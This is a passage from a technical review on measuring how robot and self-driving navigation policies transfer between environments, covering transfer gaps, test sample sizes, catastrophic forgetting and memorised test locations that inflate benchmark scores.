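A more recent experiment has most of the controls that *Air Learning* lacked. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a small wheeled robot on four kinds of simulated map: sparse maps with scattered objects, mazes, irregular networks of corridors, and mixed maps that combine open areas with narrow passages. They trained a specialist on each kind and tested every policy on 1,000 maps of each kind. These are the success rates for sparse maps and mazes.

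| What drove the robot | Sparse maps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on sparse maps | 99.5% | 3.3% |
| Policy trained on mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| Policy trained on all four kinds | 99.1% | 76.7% |
| Simple controller following a planned path at 1 m/s | 99.6% | 96.8% |

Moving a policy from sparse maps to mazes produces a raw drop of 96.2 points, of which 24.4 are due to difficulty and 71.8 to transfer. The transfer gap in the other direction is 14.9 points. The maps contain no moving people or vehicles, so this tests only layout.

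Each policy trained for 100 million steps, equivalent to about 116 days of driving. If one had trained for longer, the transfer gap would partly reflect the extra training. Slow city driving takes more steps per kilometre, so equal steps give the city policy fewer kilometres of experience. Testers should decide whether to match steps or kilometres before they see any results. They should also count the engineers' effort, since the budgets aren't equal if engineers try fifteen designs for one policy and only one for the other.

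The policy trained on all four kinds of map shows whether one network can handle both places. It had the same total budget as each specialist, yet it came within half a point of the sparse specialist on sparse maps and slightly beat the maze specialist in mazes. So the network could learn both, and the sparse specialist failed in mazes because of its training. If a jointly trained policy did much worse than the specialists, the network might be too small, or its inputs might lack something it needs, such as the local rule on turning right at a red light.

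The simple controller, which learns nothing, is a check on the difficulty difference. It steers at a fixed speed towards a point half a metre ahead on a path that a planner computes from a map. At 1 metre per second, it succeeded in 96.8% of mazes, while the maze specialist, which had no planned path to follow, succeeded in 75.1%. Mazes are therefore much less difficult than they appear from the specialist's result. When Jestel and colleagues added directions along the planned path to the inputs of a policy trained on all four kinds of map, it succeeded in 98.8% of mazes and on 98.9% of sparse maps, which leaves almost no difference in difficulty. The difficulty difference depends on the learning method and its inputs as well as the place, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a property of a city.

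Speed also affected how well the same controller performed. At 2 metres per second, it still succeeded on 83.4% of sparse maps but in only 0.8% of mazes. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 metres per second, and the better ones got through tight passages by slowing down first.

The policy's weights must stay frozen during the tests, because a policy that keeps learning in the city gradually becomes a local policy. Some systems rescale their inputs using running averages, which also need freezing.

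The scenes used to test a policy should not also be used to choose it. Krishnan and colleagues picked the best of 15 networks by its success rate on 100 scenes and reported that same rate as its home score, so the score partly reflects luck. If all 15 had a true success rate of 85% and their luck were independent, the best would score about 91% on average. The real inflation was probably smaller, because the networks differed in skill and faced the same scenes. Inflated home scores make the transfer gap look too large in both directions, because the scores away from home are not inflated in this way.

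Choosing among suburban policies by their results in the city causes the opposite error. The gap looks too small because information from the city has inflated the chosen policy's score there. Calderon and colleagues avoided this by tuning each model only on held-out data from its home domain. Test streets should also be separate from training streets, because a policy can do well on a street by memorizing it.

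Training also involves chance, such as in the network's random initial weights, so each policy needs several training runs with different random seeds. For one of the networks in the drone study, the success rate had a standard deviation of 8 points across five seeds. With that much variation, a transfer gap of 10 points between two training runs could easily be due to chance.

Every policy should also face the same test scenes, since otherwise one may get easier routes. In a simulator, a fixed random seed reproduces the obstacles, the start and the goal. It can't fully reproduce the traffic, because other road users respond to what the policy does. *CeDR-Nav* (2026), a study that transfers navigation skills between robots of different sizes, resized the maps for each robot because the same map is harder for a larger one. It then compared the two methods on identical maps.

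Finally, the policies should run on the robot's own computer. On a desktop machine, both of Krishnan and colleagues' networks took about 0.01 seconds per decision. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer that a drone might carry, the smaller network took 0.4 seconds and the larger one 0.95. A drone at its top speed of 5 metres per second covers almost five metres in 0.95 seconds. Home success fell from 91% to 80% for the smaller network and from 61% to 55% for the larger one, so a table of results measured on a desktop can be inaccurate for the robot.

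### Runs that cross the boundary

Each run in a two-by-two test starts fresh in either the suburbs or the city. But a delivery robot that leaves a suburban depot enters the city mid-run, and its speed, memory and position estimate carry over.

A car that leaves a fast road without slowing down may hit something on the first city street that it would have avoided if it had started there. A drone leaving the city centre may also carry a position error that built up between tall buildings, whereas a test that starts in the suburb would normally give it an accurate position.

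The effect of memory is harder to predict. Some policies use a recurrent network, whose internal state depends on what the robot observed earlier in the run. After twenty minutes on wide streets, that state may bias the policy towards actions that suit them. But memory can also help. Jestel and colleagues tested several policies in a small real maze. The policy trained on all kinds of map, which received only its last three sensor readings, drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. A policy with recurrent memory explored two dead ends and then reached the goal. This demonstration was too small to measure anything.

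In a simulator, testers can isolate the effect of crossing the boundary. They save the state of a run when the robot reaches the boundary, then continue the run twice from that state, once unchanged and once after clearing the robot's memory, setting its speed to one that is normal for the street and correcting its position estimate. The difference in success between the two continuations, averaged over many runs, is the effect of crossing. Testers can then reset one item at a time to find out which of them matters.

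The part of each run after the boundary needs its own score. If 95% of runs reach the boundary and 90% of those succeed in the city, the overall success rate is 85.5%, which isn't comparable with the rate for runs that start in the city. Many runs on the mixed maps of Jestel and colleagues probably cross between open areas and narrow passages, but one success rate for the whole run can't show whether the crossing caused the failures. The runs that reach the boundary are also a selected group, because those that failed earlier have dropped out. If heavy traffic caused the early failures, the remaining runs may meet lighter traffic in the city too.

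### Retraining, and a second test at home

A company that finds a large transfer gap will probably train the policy further on city data. If it then installs the new version on all its robots, including those in the suburbs, it needs to know whether the policy now performs worse there. Neural networks often lose old skills when trained only on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The two-by-two table can't show this, because neither policy was trained in both places.

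Detecting it takes a third arm of the experiment. Testers train π_sub further in the city, which gives a new policy π_sub→city, and test that policy in the suburb again:

forgetting = J(π_sub, sub) − J(π_sub→city, sub)

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Robot Navigation Generalization through Scenario Augmentation*, trained a simulated wheeled robot in one environment and then in another, with five random seeds. The robot then did poorly on two tasks in the first environment, which they interpret as a sign of catastrophic forgetting. This is plausible, but two fixed tasks are a small sample. A decisive test would compare these results with the same policy's scores on those tasks just before the second round of training.

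The retrained policy has also had more training than π_sub. Training π_sub for the same number of extra steps in the suburb would show whether the suburban score would have changed without city training. If the city training does cause forgetting, the usual remedy is to mix suburban data into it. Jestel and colleagues' results suggest that this could work, since training on all four kinds of map at once lowered performance on sparse maps by only 0.4 points. But they trained from scratch, and a policy already trained in the suburb might respond differently.

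### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the local policy truly succeeds in 90% of city episodes and the transferred policy in 85%. The number of independent episodes that each policy needs for the test to detect this difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference between p₁ and p₂. The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 episodes per policy.

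With 100 episodes per policy, as in the drone study, the chance of detecting this difference is about one in five. A test of that size can reliably detect only larger differences, such as a fall from 90% to 75%. *COMPASS* (2025), a study of navigation policies for different kinds of robot, used 640 trials in each environment, which would give about a 77% chance of detecting the smaller difference.

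Measuring rarer events takes more episodes. Distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 episodes per policy. Comparing the transfer gaps in the two directions also takes more episodes, because it involves four scores instead of two. At success rates of around 85 to 90%, detecting that one gap is 5 percentage points larger than the other takes roughly 1,360 episodes for each of the four scores.

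Testing both policies on the same scenes can reduce these numbers. Only scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails contribute to the difference between them. If the local policy alone succeeds in 7.5% of scenes and the transferred policy alone in 2.5%, about 310 shared scenes are enough to detect the same 5-point difference.

All these figures assume independent episodes, and scenes cut from one drive are not independent. They share weather, traffic and often the same few streets. If each drive supplies m scenes and the correlation between the outcomes of two scenes from one drive is ρ, then n scenes are worth only about

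n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For example, 34 drives with 20 scenes each make 680 scenes, but with a correlation of 0.2 they are worth about 140.

A margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole drives. The analyst draws 34 drives at random from the original 34, allowing repeats, keeps all the scenes in each, and recalculates the transfer gap. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works badly with only a handful of drives, because five drives in one week can't represent a city, however many scenes they contain.

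Random seeds raise a similar problem. Jestel and colleagues' maze specialist averaged 66.8% over the four kinds of map, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three training seeds. For a claim about the training method, the 95% interval is nearly 9 points either way, and testing on more maps would barely narrow it. If the claim is instead about one frozen policy that a company is about to install, variation between seeds no longer matters, and precision depends on the number of independent test scenes.

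### What a success rate leaves out

Even a very precise success rate doesn't distinguish collisions from timeouts. On the mixed maps, the sparse specialist succeeded in 50.5% of runs and the maze specialist in 41.9%, so an operator who looked only at success would choose the sparse specialist. But it collided in 49.3% of runs, almost three times the maze specialist's 17.4%. The rest of the maze specialist's failures were timeouts.

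The decomposition works for any outcome, so testers can apply it to each kind of failure separately. For the move from sparse maps to mazes, it gives the following changes in percentage points.

| Change | Total | Difficulty | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in success | 96.2 | 24.4 | 71.8 |
| Rise in collisions | 96.2 | 2.3 | 93.9 |
| Rise in timeouts | 0.0 | 22.1 | −22.1 |

Difficulty accounts for a quarter of the drop in success but almost none of the increase in collisions, because the maze specialist collided in only 2.8% of mazes. When it failed, it usually ran out of time, while the sparse specialist drove into the walls. The collision row matters most for a safety claim, and the success rate makes the transfer problem look smaller than it is.

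A higher success rate can be equally misleading. In one of the two test layouts in *CeDR-Nav*, the new method raised average success from 73.6% to 96.8%, mainly because fewer runs timed out. Collision rates stayed about the same, so the robots were not much safer.

Successful runs can also get worse after transfer. When Krishnan and colleagues moved the larger network from the desktop to the Raspberry Pi, its success rate fell by only 6 percentage points, but the average flight took 65% longer, which matters for a drone with a small battery.

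Collision rates also don't measure severity. By Waymo's account, the robotaxi in Santa Monica had slowed by almost two-thirds when it hit the child. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the car hit with about an eighth of the energy it would have had without braking, but a collision rate would count both cases equally. Moving from a suburb to a city could make collisions more frequent but less severe on average, or the reverse. To find out which, testers have to record the speed of each impact and what the robot hit.

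## How remembered places inflate test scores

A driving policy can do well on a street for two reasons. It may be good at interpreting street scenes in general, in which case it would do about as well on a street absent from its training data. Or its training data may include the test street, so that a shopfront or traffic sign in the camera image is enough for it to reproduce the path that earlier cars took. The second ability doesn't help on new streets, but an ordinary test score doesn't separate it from the first.

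In a two-way transfer test, memory of the training streets raises only the home scores, so it makes the transfer gap look too large in both directions. In an invented example, a city policy scores 85 on new city streets and 91 on the streets it trained on, while a suburban policy scores 80 in the city. The transfer gap is then 5 points if testers use new streets and 11 if they use the city policy's training streets, although the suburban policy is the same in both cases. Memory of suburban streets also inflates the suburban policy's raw drop in score when it moves to the city.

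Memory can shift the measured difference in difficulty between city and suburb in either direction. If it adds 6 points to the score in a compact city centre that the recording cars crossed many times, but only 2 in a sprawling suburb, the city will look 4 points easier, relative to the suburb, than it is.

### Maps drawn from memory

Researchers first ran into this problem with networks that draw the lane lines, road edges and crossings around a car from its current camera images. Many of these networks are trained on nuScenes, whose roughly 1,000 drives cover only about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. The standard split puts each drive in either the training set or a test set, but the recording cars drove the same streets repeatedly. *StreamMapNet* (2023) reported that more than 85% of the locations in the nuScenes validation set also appear in the training set. For Argoverse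 2, a larger collection from six US cities, the overlap was 54%.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) divided both collections by place and retrained the networks to measure how much this overlap had raised scores. On nuScenes, the accuracy of MapTRv2, a leading camera-based method, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on a 100-point scale. On Argoverse 2 it fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

Even if the new test streets were harder, that can't explain all of the paper's results. One network trained on the original split correctly drew a lane divider that trucks and barriers hid from the cameras. Stronger evidence comes from training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, which raised its accuracy by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the separated one. The extra frames mostly showed the same streets from a few metres further along, which evidently helps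 a network remember those streets but hardly helps it map others.

*Polymap* (2025) noted that most mapping methods still used the original split. The choice of replacement split also matters a little. *MapLightning* (2026) finds 2.1% overlap in the nuScenes split used by *StreamMapNet* and almost none in the one from *Localization Is All You Evaluate*.

But a car can drive well with a poor map, so these results don't show that memory affects the driving itself.

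### Same scenes, different training streets

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, tested that on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark made from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In its first version, which *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the policy receives the sensor data from one moment of a drive and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along the plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The test is open-loop, but it scores what would have happened instead of the distance from the human driver's path. The score for one scene is

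score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Each is otherwise 1. EP measures progress, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and C measures comfort. When the overall score is multiplied by 100, human drivers average about 95.

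In this benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues split the data again, assigning whole districts to training, validation or testing while keeping all four cities in each set. This cut the overlap to 0.2%. They trained one version of each model on the original training set and another on the new one, then compared the two on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The first version had usually trained on other drives past the same spot, but the second never had.

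Three of the four models use sensors. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and laser data, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. DrivoR comes from *Driving on Registers* (2026), which reported a near-human score of 93.7 on the standard test. The fourth model, Ego-MLP, receives only data on the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place.

| Model | Original version | Separated version | Loss overall | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss where none had |
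|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points, and Ego-MLP, which has no sensors, lost 1.5. It can't recognise streets, so its loss gives a rough idea of how much the different mix of training data matters by itself.

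If the separated training set were simply worse, models trained on it should do worse everywhere. To test this, Poh and colleagues sorted the scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction (last two columns). When trained on the separated set, DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points lower on the 6,769 scenes where one had, but only 0.7 lower on the 1,172 where none had, a difference within the margin of error. The original version also led by about 7 points on scenes it had trained on, so having seen the place helped about as much as having seen the scene itself.

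The unvisited scenes are not a random sample, since 739 are in Singapore. But the pattern also holds within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh separately for DiffusionDrive and LTF. Las Vegas has too few unvisited scenes to tell. The pattern is weaker for DrivoR, whose result in Boston is compatible with no effect and which had only one training run per split. The odd figure of −2.8 for LTF comes from about ten Singapore drives by a single vehicle. Without those drives, it shrinks to −0.2.

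Both versions of each model had to be tested on the same scenes. When Poh and colleagues instead scored each version on its own split's test set, as a leaderboard would, differences in the two sets' mix of cities and scenes hid much of the effect. DiffusionDrive lost only 2.1 points and LTF 0.3, while Ego-MLP gained 2.3.

Most of the loss came from complete failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 5.4% of the scenes when trained on the original split and in 10.6% when trained on the separated one. In the remaining scenes, its average score fell by 1.4 points. A company that quoted the 5.4% figure for streets its cars had never visited would understate the rate of complete failures by about half.

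Some of these zeros are harsh penalties for small deviations. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, the separated versions of DiffusionDrive and LTF planned paths a few decimetres further left than the originals did and scored 0 instead of 98. About half of DrivoR's loss came from leaving the road by less than half a metre. Larger exits contributed most to DiffusionDrive's loss, so its failures are harder to attribute to harsh scoring.

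DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, which allows a more direct check. About 65% of the mapped area is outside every camera image or hidden behind something. Poh and colleagues scored the drawn road by dividing the area where it overlaps the true road by the total area the two cover, so a perfect drawing scores 1. The original DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on ground it couldn't see. The separated version scored 0.54 and 0.48. Roads tend to continue, so a network can infer a good deal about hidden road, but it should still score lower there than on visible ground. The model uses only the current moment, so it can't have seen the hidden part earlier in the drive. In one scene, the original versions left out a drivable area that was missing from the official map, although the cameras showed it.

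Training a network to draw maps doesn't cause the memorising. When Poh and colleagues removed that task, the gap stayed at about 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and grew to 5.8 for LTF. DrivoR never had a map task.

They also trained SparseDrive, another planner, on the original and separated splits of nuScenes. Its map accuracy fell from 55.1 to 22.3 and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Its object detection accuracy also fell, from 41.8 to 32.8. *Polymap* had argued that overlap doesn't affect object detection, because different vehicles are on the road each time, and this result makes that claim less certain. But each version was tested on scenes from its own split, so some of the decline may be due to harder streets.

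### The Pittsburgh exclusion

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had already looked for memorised places and found no sign of them. In their main experiment, they replaced DrivoR's current camera images with stored image features from earlier drives past the same spot. This version scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. Knowing the place and the car's own motion is therefore nearly enough for a top score, even with no view of the current traffic.

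A normal policy could get that knowledge of the place by remembering the street or by looking at it. To find out which, Löwens and colleagues trained DrivoR without any Pittsburgh scenes and tested it in Pittsburgh, using the second version of NAVSIM. It scored 39.0 with Pittsburgh in its training data and 42.7 without. They did the same with two simulated towns in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, where the driving score was 61.0 with the towns and 61.2 without. They concluded that memorised geography was unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

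That conclusion is narrower than it may sound, and the later results are consistent with much of it. DrivoR still scored 89.7 on the scenes of Poh and colleagues after training that excluded those places, so most of its score doesn't depend on remembering them. The disagreement is about whether memory adds a few points.

Poh and colleagues replied by repeating the exclusion with DiffusionDrive and LTF on logged scenes, which use the original recorded images. Each model's score fell by about 11 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one point in the other cities.

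| Model | Change in Pittsburgh on logged scenes, NAVSIM version 1 | Change on logged scenes, version 2 | Change on the full version 2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −10.8 | −19.4 | not possible |
| LTF | −10.6 | −15.9 | no result |
| DrivoR | no result | no result | +3.7 |

Remembered places may not explain all of those 11 points. Removing a whole city from the training data also removes whatever is typical of its roads, and even Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The separated split measures the effect of memory more cleanly because it keeps part of every city in the training data.

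The table also shows that no model has results on both logged scenes alone and the full version 2 test. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes that test. Its first stage uses a logged scene, much as before. In the second, the policy plans again from pre-rendered images of the street. These show the view from various positions around the point the human driver reached four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side. Positions closer to the end of the policy's first plan get more weight. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. The rendered scenes have no laser data, so DiffusionDrive cannot take the full test.

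DrivoR probably does memorise Pittsburgh. Its separated version lost 9.1 points there on logged scenes where a training drive had passed, but only 1.4 points where none had.

Re-rendering may instead weaken the benefit of memory. A rendered street might look different enough to prevent recognition, or a remembered path might be wrong for a car that starts 2 metres to the side. If memory raises the first-stage score and lowers the second, the two effects can largely cancel when the scores are multiplied. With invented scores, a policy that remembers the street gets 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, and one that doesn't gets 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42.

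Chance may also explain the 3.7-point rise. The logged part of this test has only 174 Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives. On those scenes, the 95% interval for LTF's loss runs from 9.8 to 22.7 points. With that much uncertainty, a 3.7-point rise is little evidence of improvement, and a real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

The Bench2Drive result is some evidence for Löwens and colleagues' view, because the benchmark doesn't re-render real streets and the car drives whole routes. But remembering places helps less on that benchmark. DrivoR scored only 34.7 with memories instead of cameras, compared with 61.0 with cameras. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory affects scores on re-rendered scenes. The most useful missing experiments would test DrivoR without Pittsburgh on logged scenes and LTF without Pittsburgh on the full test, each with several training runs and a separate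 score for each stage.

### Separating by place

A team planning a transfer test can rule out memory without waiting for that answer, by separating training and test data by place and not only by recording. For a test between a suburb and a dense city, the team would set aside whole districts in both before training starts and measure all four scores there. Neither study compared a suburb with a dense city, so the size of the memory effect in such a test is unknown. But an effect of 3 to 6 points would be enough to double a true transfer gap of the same size.

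The districts need space between them. Poh and colleagues found that the benefit of memory was largest within 2 metres of a training drive and disappeared beyond 5 metres. But a four-second plan at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres, and cameras see further than that, so it seems sensible to leave out a block or so along each boundary. The districts set aside for testing should also have the same kinds of junction and road as the rest, or the test will measure a difference in difficulty.

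The validation data that engineers use to choose between designs also need to be geographically separate from the training data. In the original NAVSIM split, 83.8% of validation scenes are close to a training scene, which favours whichever design best memorises its training scenes. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that teaching MapTRv2 to estimate depth, which had appeared to improve its maps on the original nuScenes split, brought no significant gain on a geographically separated one.

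A team that has already trained on every district can still sort its test scenes by whether a training drive passed nearby, as Poh and colleagues did. Running a model without sensors on the same scenes helps show whether the two groups of scenes differ for some other reason.

Testing a policy in a separate district of the city it was trained in shows how well it handles new streets in a familiar city, but moving to a new city is a bigger change. MapTRv2's accuracy on nuScenes was 26.2 when the test streets were in the same cities as the training streets, and averaged 21.4 when they were in different cities.

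If a robotaxi will only ever serve the streets it trained on, its score on those streets is a fair estimate of how it will drive there, because remembering them will help it in service too. The estimate applies only while the streets match the recordings, and roadworks can change a lane overnight.

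## Whether training in crowded places covers sparse ones

A company that can afford to train in only one kind of place might choose the dense city, on the theory that a policy that can drive there can drive anywhere. If the theory is right, the transfer gap from city to suburb is close to zero, and the company can skip suburban training altogether. The argument needs three premises:

1. Crowded places contain the situations found in sparse ones.
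2. A policy can learn to drive in a crowded place at all.
3. Sparse places make no demands of their own.

Earlier results are mixed. The *Air Learning* drone policy trained among moving obstacles came within 2 points of the local policy in the empty arena, but the robot that Jestel and colleagues trained in mazes scored 15 points below the local policy on sparse maps.

None of the experiments in this section trains one policy in a suburb and another in a dense city, which would be the most direct test, so each tests only part of the argument. The places they compare differ in the number of obstacles, the arrangement of walls, the map of the town or the road network beneath a drone, and most have no moving traffic.

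### Situations that crowded places lack

Very crowded places have short clear stretches but practically no long ones. In the random-obstacle model used earlier, a ten-metre strip is clear about once in 25 times at 0.16 obstacles per square metre. A million such strips in training would include about 40,000 clear ones, which is probably plenty for a policy to learn to drive straight ahead. Clear stretches quickly become rarer as they get longer. A 50-metre strip is clear 37% of the time at 0.01 obstacles per square metre, but only about once in nine million times at 0.16.

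Whether training in crowded places covers sparse ones depends on how far the robot's sensors reach. The four-legged robot in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* has a laser scanner that reaches 10 metres. A clear path of 50 metres gives it the same reading straight ahead as a clear path of 10 metres, so it doesn't need separate practice on the longer one. A car's cameras reach much further, so a long empty road may look unlike anything in the training of a policy that uses them.

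Training in a crowded place can also fail to prepare a policy for a sparser one if the obstacles there behave differently. In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) trained simulated drones among fixed obstacles and then tested them among moving ones. With 80 fixed obstacles, their new policy succeeded on 93.8% of flights and an older baseline on 87.5%. With only 10 to 18 moving obstacles, the average success rates fell to 73.9% and 64.0%, and every failure was a collision. In a separate test with ten obstacles crossing the arena, the baseline's success rate fell from 83.3% when the obstacles moved at 1 metre per second to 37.5% at 5 metres per second. Each speed was tested on only 24 flights, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

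Training in an arena full of pillars doesn't prepare a drone for one object crossing an otherwise empty space. Real city centres have moving traffic, so the problem is smaller there than in these simulations. But most of that traffic is slow, so a policy trained downtown may rarely have encountered a car approaching at 70 km/h, as one might at a suburban junction.

### Density sweeps

The same drone study has the most detailed results on fixed obstacles. Azad and colleagues added three terms to the baseline's reward formula, which encourage the drone to point its camera where it is going and penalise sideways flight and speed near obstacles. They also trained the new policy with a wider range of commanded speeds. They tested both policies in 18 scenarios with 5 to 80 obstacles, flying each policy 128 times per scenario. The obstacles were clustered around the goal so that the drone couldn't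 simply bypass them. On average, the new policy succeeded in 97.1% of flights and collided in 2.9%, compared with 90.3% and 8.2% for the baseline.

Five of the scenarios have the same arena size, 25 metres, and the same range of commanded speeds, but different numbers of obstacles. The last column of the table gives the success rate of a policy from another simulator, DiffAero, tested in that simulator on the same scenario specifications.

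| Obstacles | Baseline | ClearNav | DiffAero policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| 30 | 89.8% | 96.1% | 75.4% |
| 60 | 87.5% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| 80 | 87.5% | 93.8% | 34.5% |

When the number of obstacles rose from 5 to 80, the ClearNav policy's score fell by 6 points, the baseline's by 12.5 and the DiffAero policy's by 60. Part of the difference may come from the simulators, which differ in flight physics, images and time limits. Still, the table shows that a statement such as "density lowers the score by 12 points" means little without the policy and simulator that produced it.

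The table, read from bottom to top, is some evidence that training in clutter covers open space. Both of Azad and colleagues' policies finished training in cluttered scenes, and both then succeeded on all 128 flights among five obstacles. If those flights were independent, the true failure rate is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, so a policy trained in sparse scenes could hardly have done much better. But both policies had started training in an empty walled arena, so the result doesn't show that clutter alone would have been enough.

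A company that tests robots only in sparse places can also miss an important difference between policies. Azad and colleagues trained one more policy with only the penalty on speed near obstacles. On new open-arena scenes like those of the first training stage, it and the baseline both succeeded about 99% of the time at the same average speed. They then gave both policies the same commanded speeds in four cluttered scenarios. Both succeeded on 98.4% of flights with 10 obstacles, but with 30, the new policy succeeded on every flight and the baseline on 89.1%. Over the four scenarios, the collision rate was 8.4% for the baseline and 2.6% for the new policy.

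The AI-run experiments on the four-legged robot covered a wider range of training methods, all at a training density of 0.04 trees per square metre. The five starting policies, one for each method, scored between 63.0 and 85.8 on a weighted average of their success rates at six test densities from 0.01 to 0.16. The two best were trained by reinforcement learning, and they held up best at high density. So the training method affected how well a policy performed at densities it had not trained at.

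The design is, however, a weak test of whether training in crowded places covers sparse ones. The weighted average gives two-thirds of its weight to the three densities above the training density and only two-ninths to the two below. A policy that lost 20 points at both of the lower densities would lose just 4.4 points overall. The preprint also counts only the higher densities as lying outside the training conditions. It thus assumes that a policy trained at 0.04 can handle 0.01, which is the point in question.

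One of the study's results suggests that the assumption isn't always safe. A change to the network's output improved the overall score but noticeably worsened performance at sparse density. Because no policy was trained in the densest forest (0.16), the study can't show how such a policy would do in the most open one.

### What open places demand

Training in mazes did not teach Jestel and colleagues' robot everything it needed for sparse maps. With no walls nearby, it tended to drive past the goal and then circle it until time ran out. Jestel and colleagues attribute this to the robot having learned a driving speed suited to corridors.

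That is probably only part of the explanation. On sparse maps, the robot ran out of time in 6.0% of runs but collided in 9.4%, so circling doesn't directly account for most of its failures. Some collisions may have followed an overshoot. Or the robot may not have recognised the obstacles, because the sparse maps contain circles and irregular polygons, while the mazes contain only walls. If so, the mazes, though harder, again lacked something the robot needed in training.

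Higher speed is a more general demand of sparse places. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) trained a simulated car whose laser readings stop at 30 metres and whose target speed never exceeds 6.5 metres per second, or about 23 km/h. With the braking figures used earlier (a half-second delay, then 6 metres per second squared), the car needs about 7 metres to stop from that speed, well within its sensor range. From 60 km/h it would need about 31 metres, slightly more than that range. Practice in a slow town would not fix this, because the limit is in the sensor. Robotaxis on freeways face a stronger form of the same problem.

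A policy trained in a crowded place could stay safe on an open road by driving slowly, and its success rate would not show this. The simple controller that Jestel and colleagues ran at 1 metre per second succeeded on 96.8% of all maps, but its successful runs averaged 15.4 seconds, while the learned policies that followed the same kind of planned path took less than 8 seconds.

Something similar happened to the drone baseline, which had trained with commanded speeds of 1 to 5 metres per second. When Azad and colleagues commanded 7 to 10, it succeeded on 90.6% of flights but averaged only 2.65 metres per second, hardly more than the 2.36 it flew at when they commanded 3 to 6. The ClearNav policy, trained with commands of up to 10, averaged 5.09 and succeeded on 94.5%. Slow flight in an empty sky mainly wastes time and battery, but a car driving at 25 km/h on a 60 km/h road also forces other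 drivers to brake or overtake.

Open places may also have few landmarks. Many robots estimate their position by matching sensor readings to a stored map, as Jestel and colleagues' real robot did in the laboratory with a laser scanner. In the middle of a large empty car park, such a scanner may have little to match, and a policy trained between walls would not have encountered poor position estimates. None of these simulation studies tests this, because their simulators supply the policy with the location of the goal or the route. Satellite positioning often works better in the open than between tall buildings, so a robot that uses both methods may not have this problem.

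Sparse roads can cause problems even for a robot that never drives on them. Wang, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *AERIS*, trained simulated teams of drones to give people on the ground a radio connection while tracking moving targets by radio. In training, the people and targets moved at random over a 500-metre square. The simulated drones then flew over three maps of real roads in Hong Kong, where the people and targets kept to the roads.

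| Road map | Road per square km | Total reward, three drones | Total reward, six drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense grid | 72.6 km | 648 | 1,288 |
| Arterial corridor | 15.5 km | 521 | 390 |
| Sparse local roads | 9.8 km | 532 | 874 |

The rewards in the table are for the study's own training method. With three drones, eight of the nine methods that Wang and colleagues compared earned their highest rewards on the dense grid. The reward for one of the stronger alternatives fell from 571 there to 258 on the sparse roads and −54 on the corridor.

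The lower reward on the corridor is probably due to people and targets clustering along a few roads, which makes the drones cluster above them. With three drones, pairs came within 30 metres of each other more than four times as often there as on the dense grid. But such close approaches were rarer on the sparse local roads than on the grid, so the lower reward on those roads must have another cause, such as slightly worse radio service.

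These results are weak evidence that sparse places make demands of their own. No policy was trained on the dense grid, but people who wander at random probably move more like people on a dense grid than like people on a single corridor, so the dense map may have been the closest to the training data. There was also no locally trained policy, so the differences could be entirely due to difficulty. The table does show that road density alone doesn't determine how hard a place is, because with six drones the corridor was much harder than the sparser local roads.

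### Density against variety

In the full cross-test by Jestel and colleagues, training on the hardest kind of map did not give the best results on other kinds, which contradicts the idea that difficulty is what makes training useful elsewhere. Rows show where a policy trained and columns show where it was tested. The last column gives its average success on the kinds of map it hadn't trained on.

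| Trained on | Sparse maps | Mazes | Corridor networks | Mixed maps | Average on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse maps | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 34.5% |
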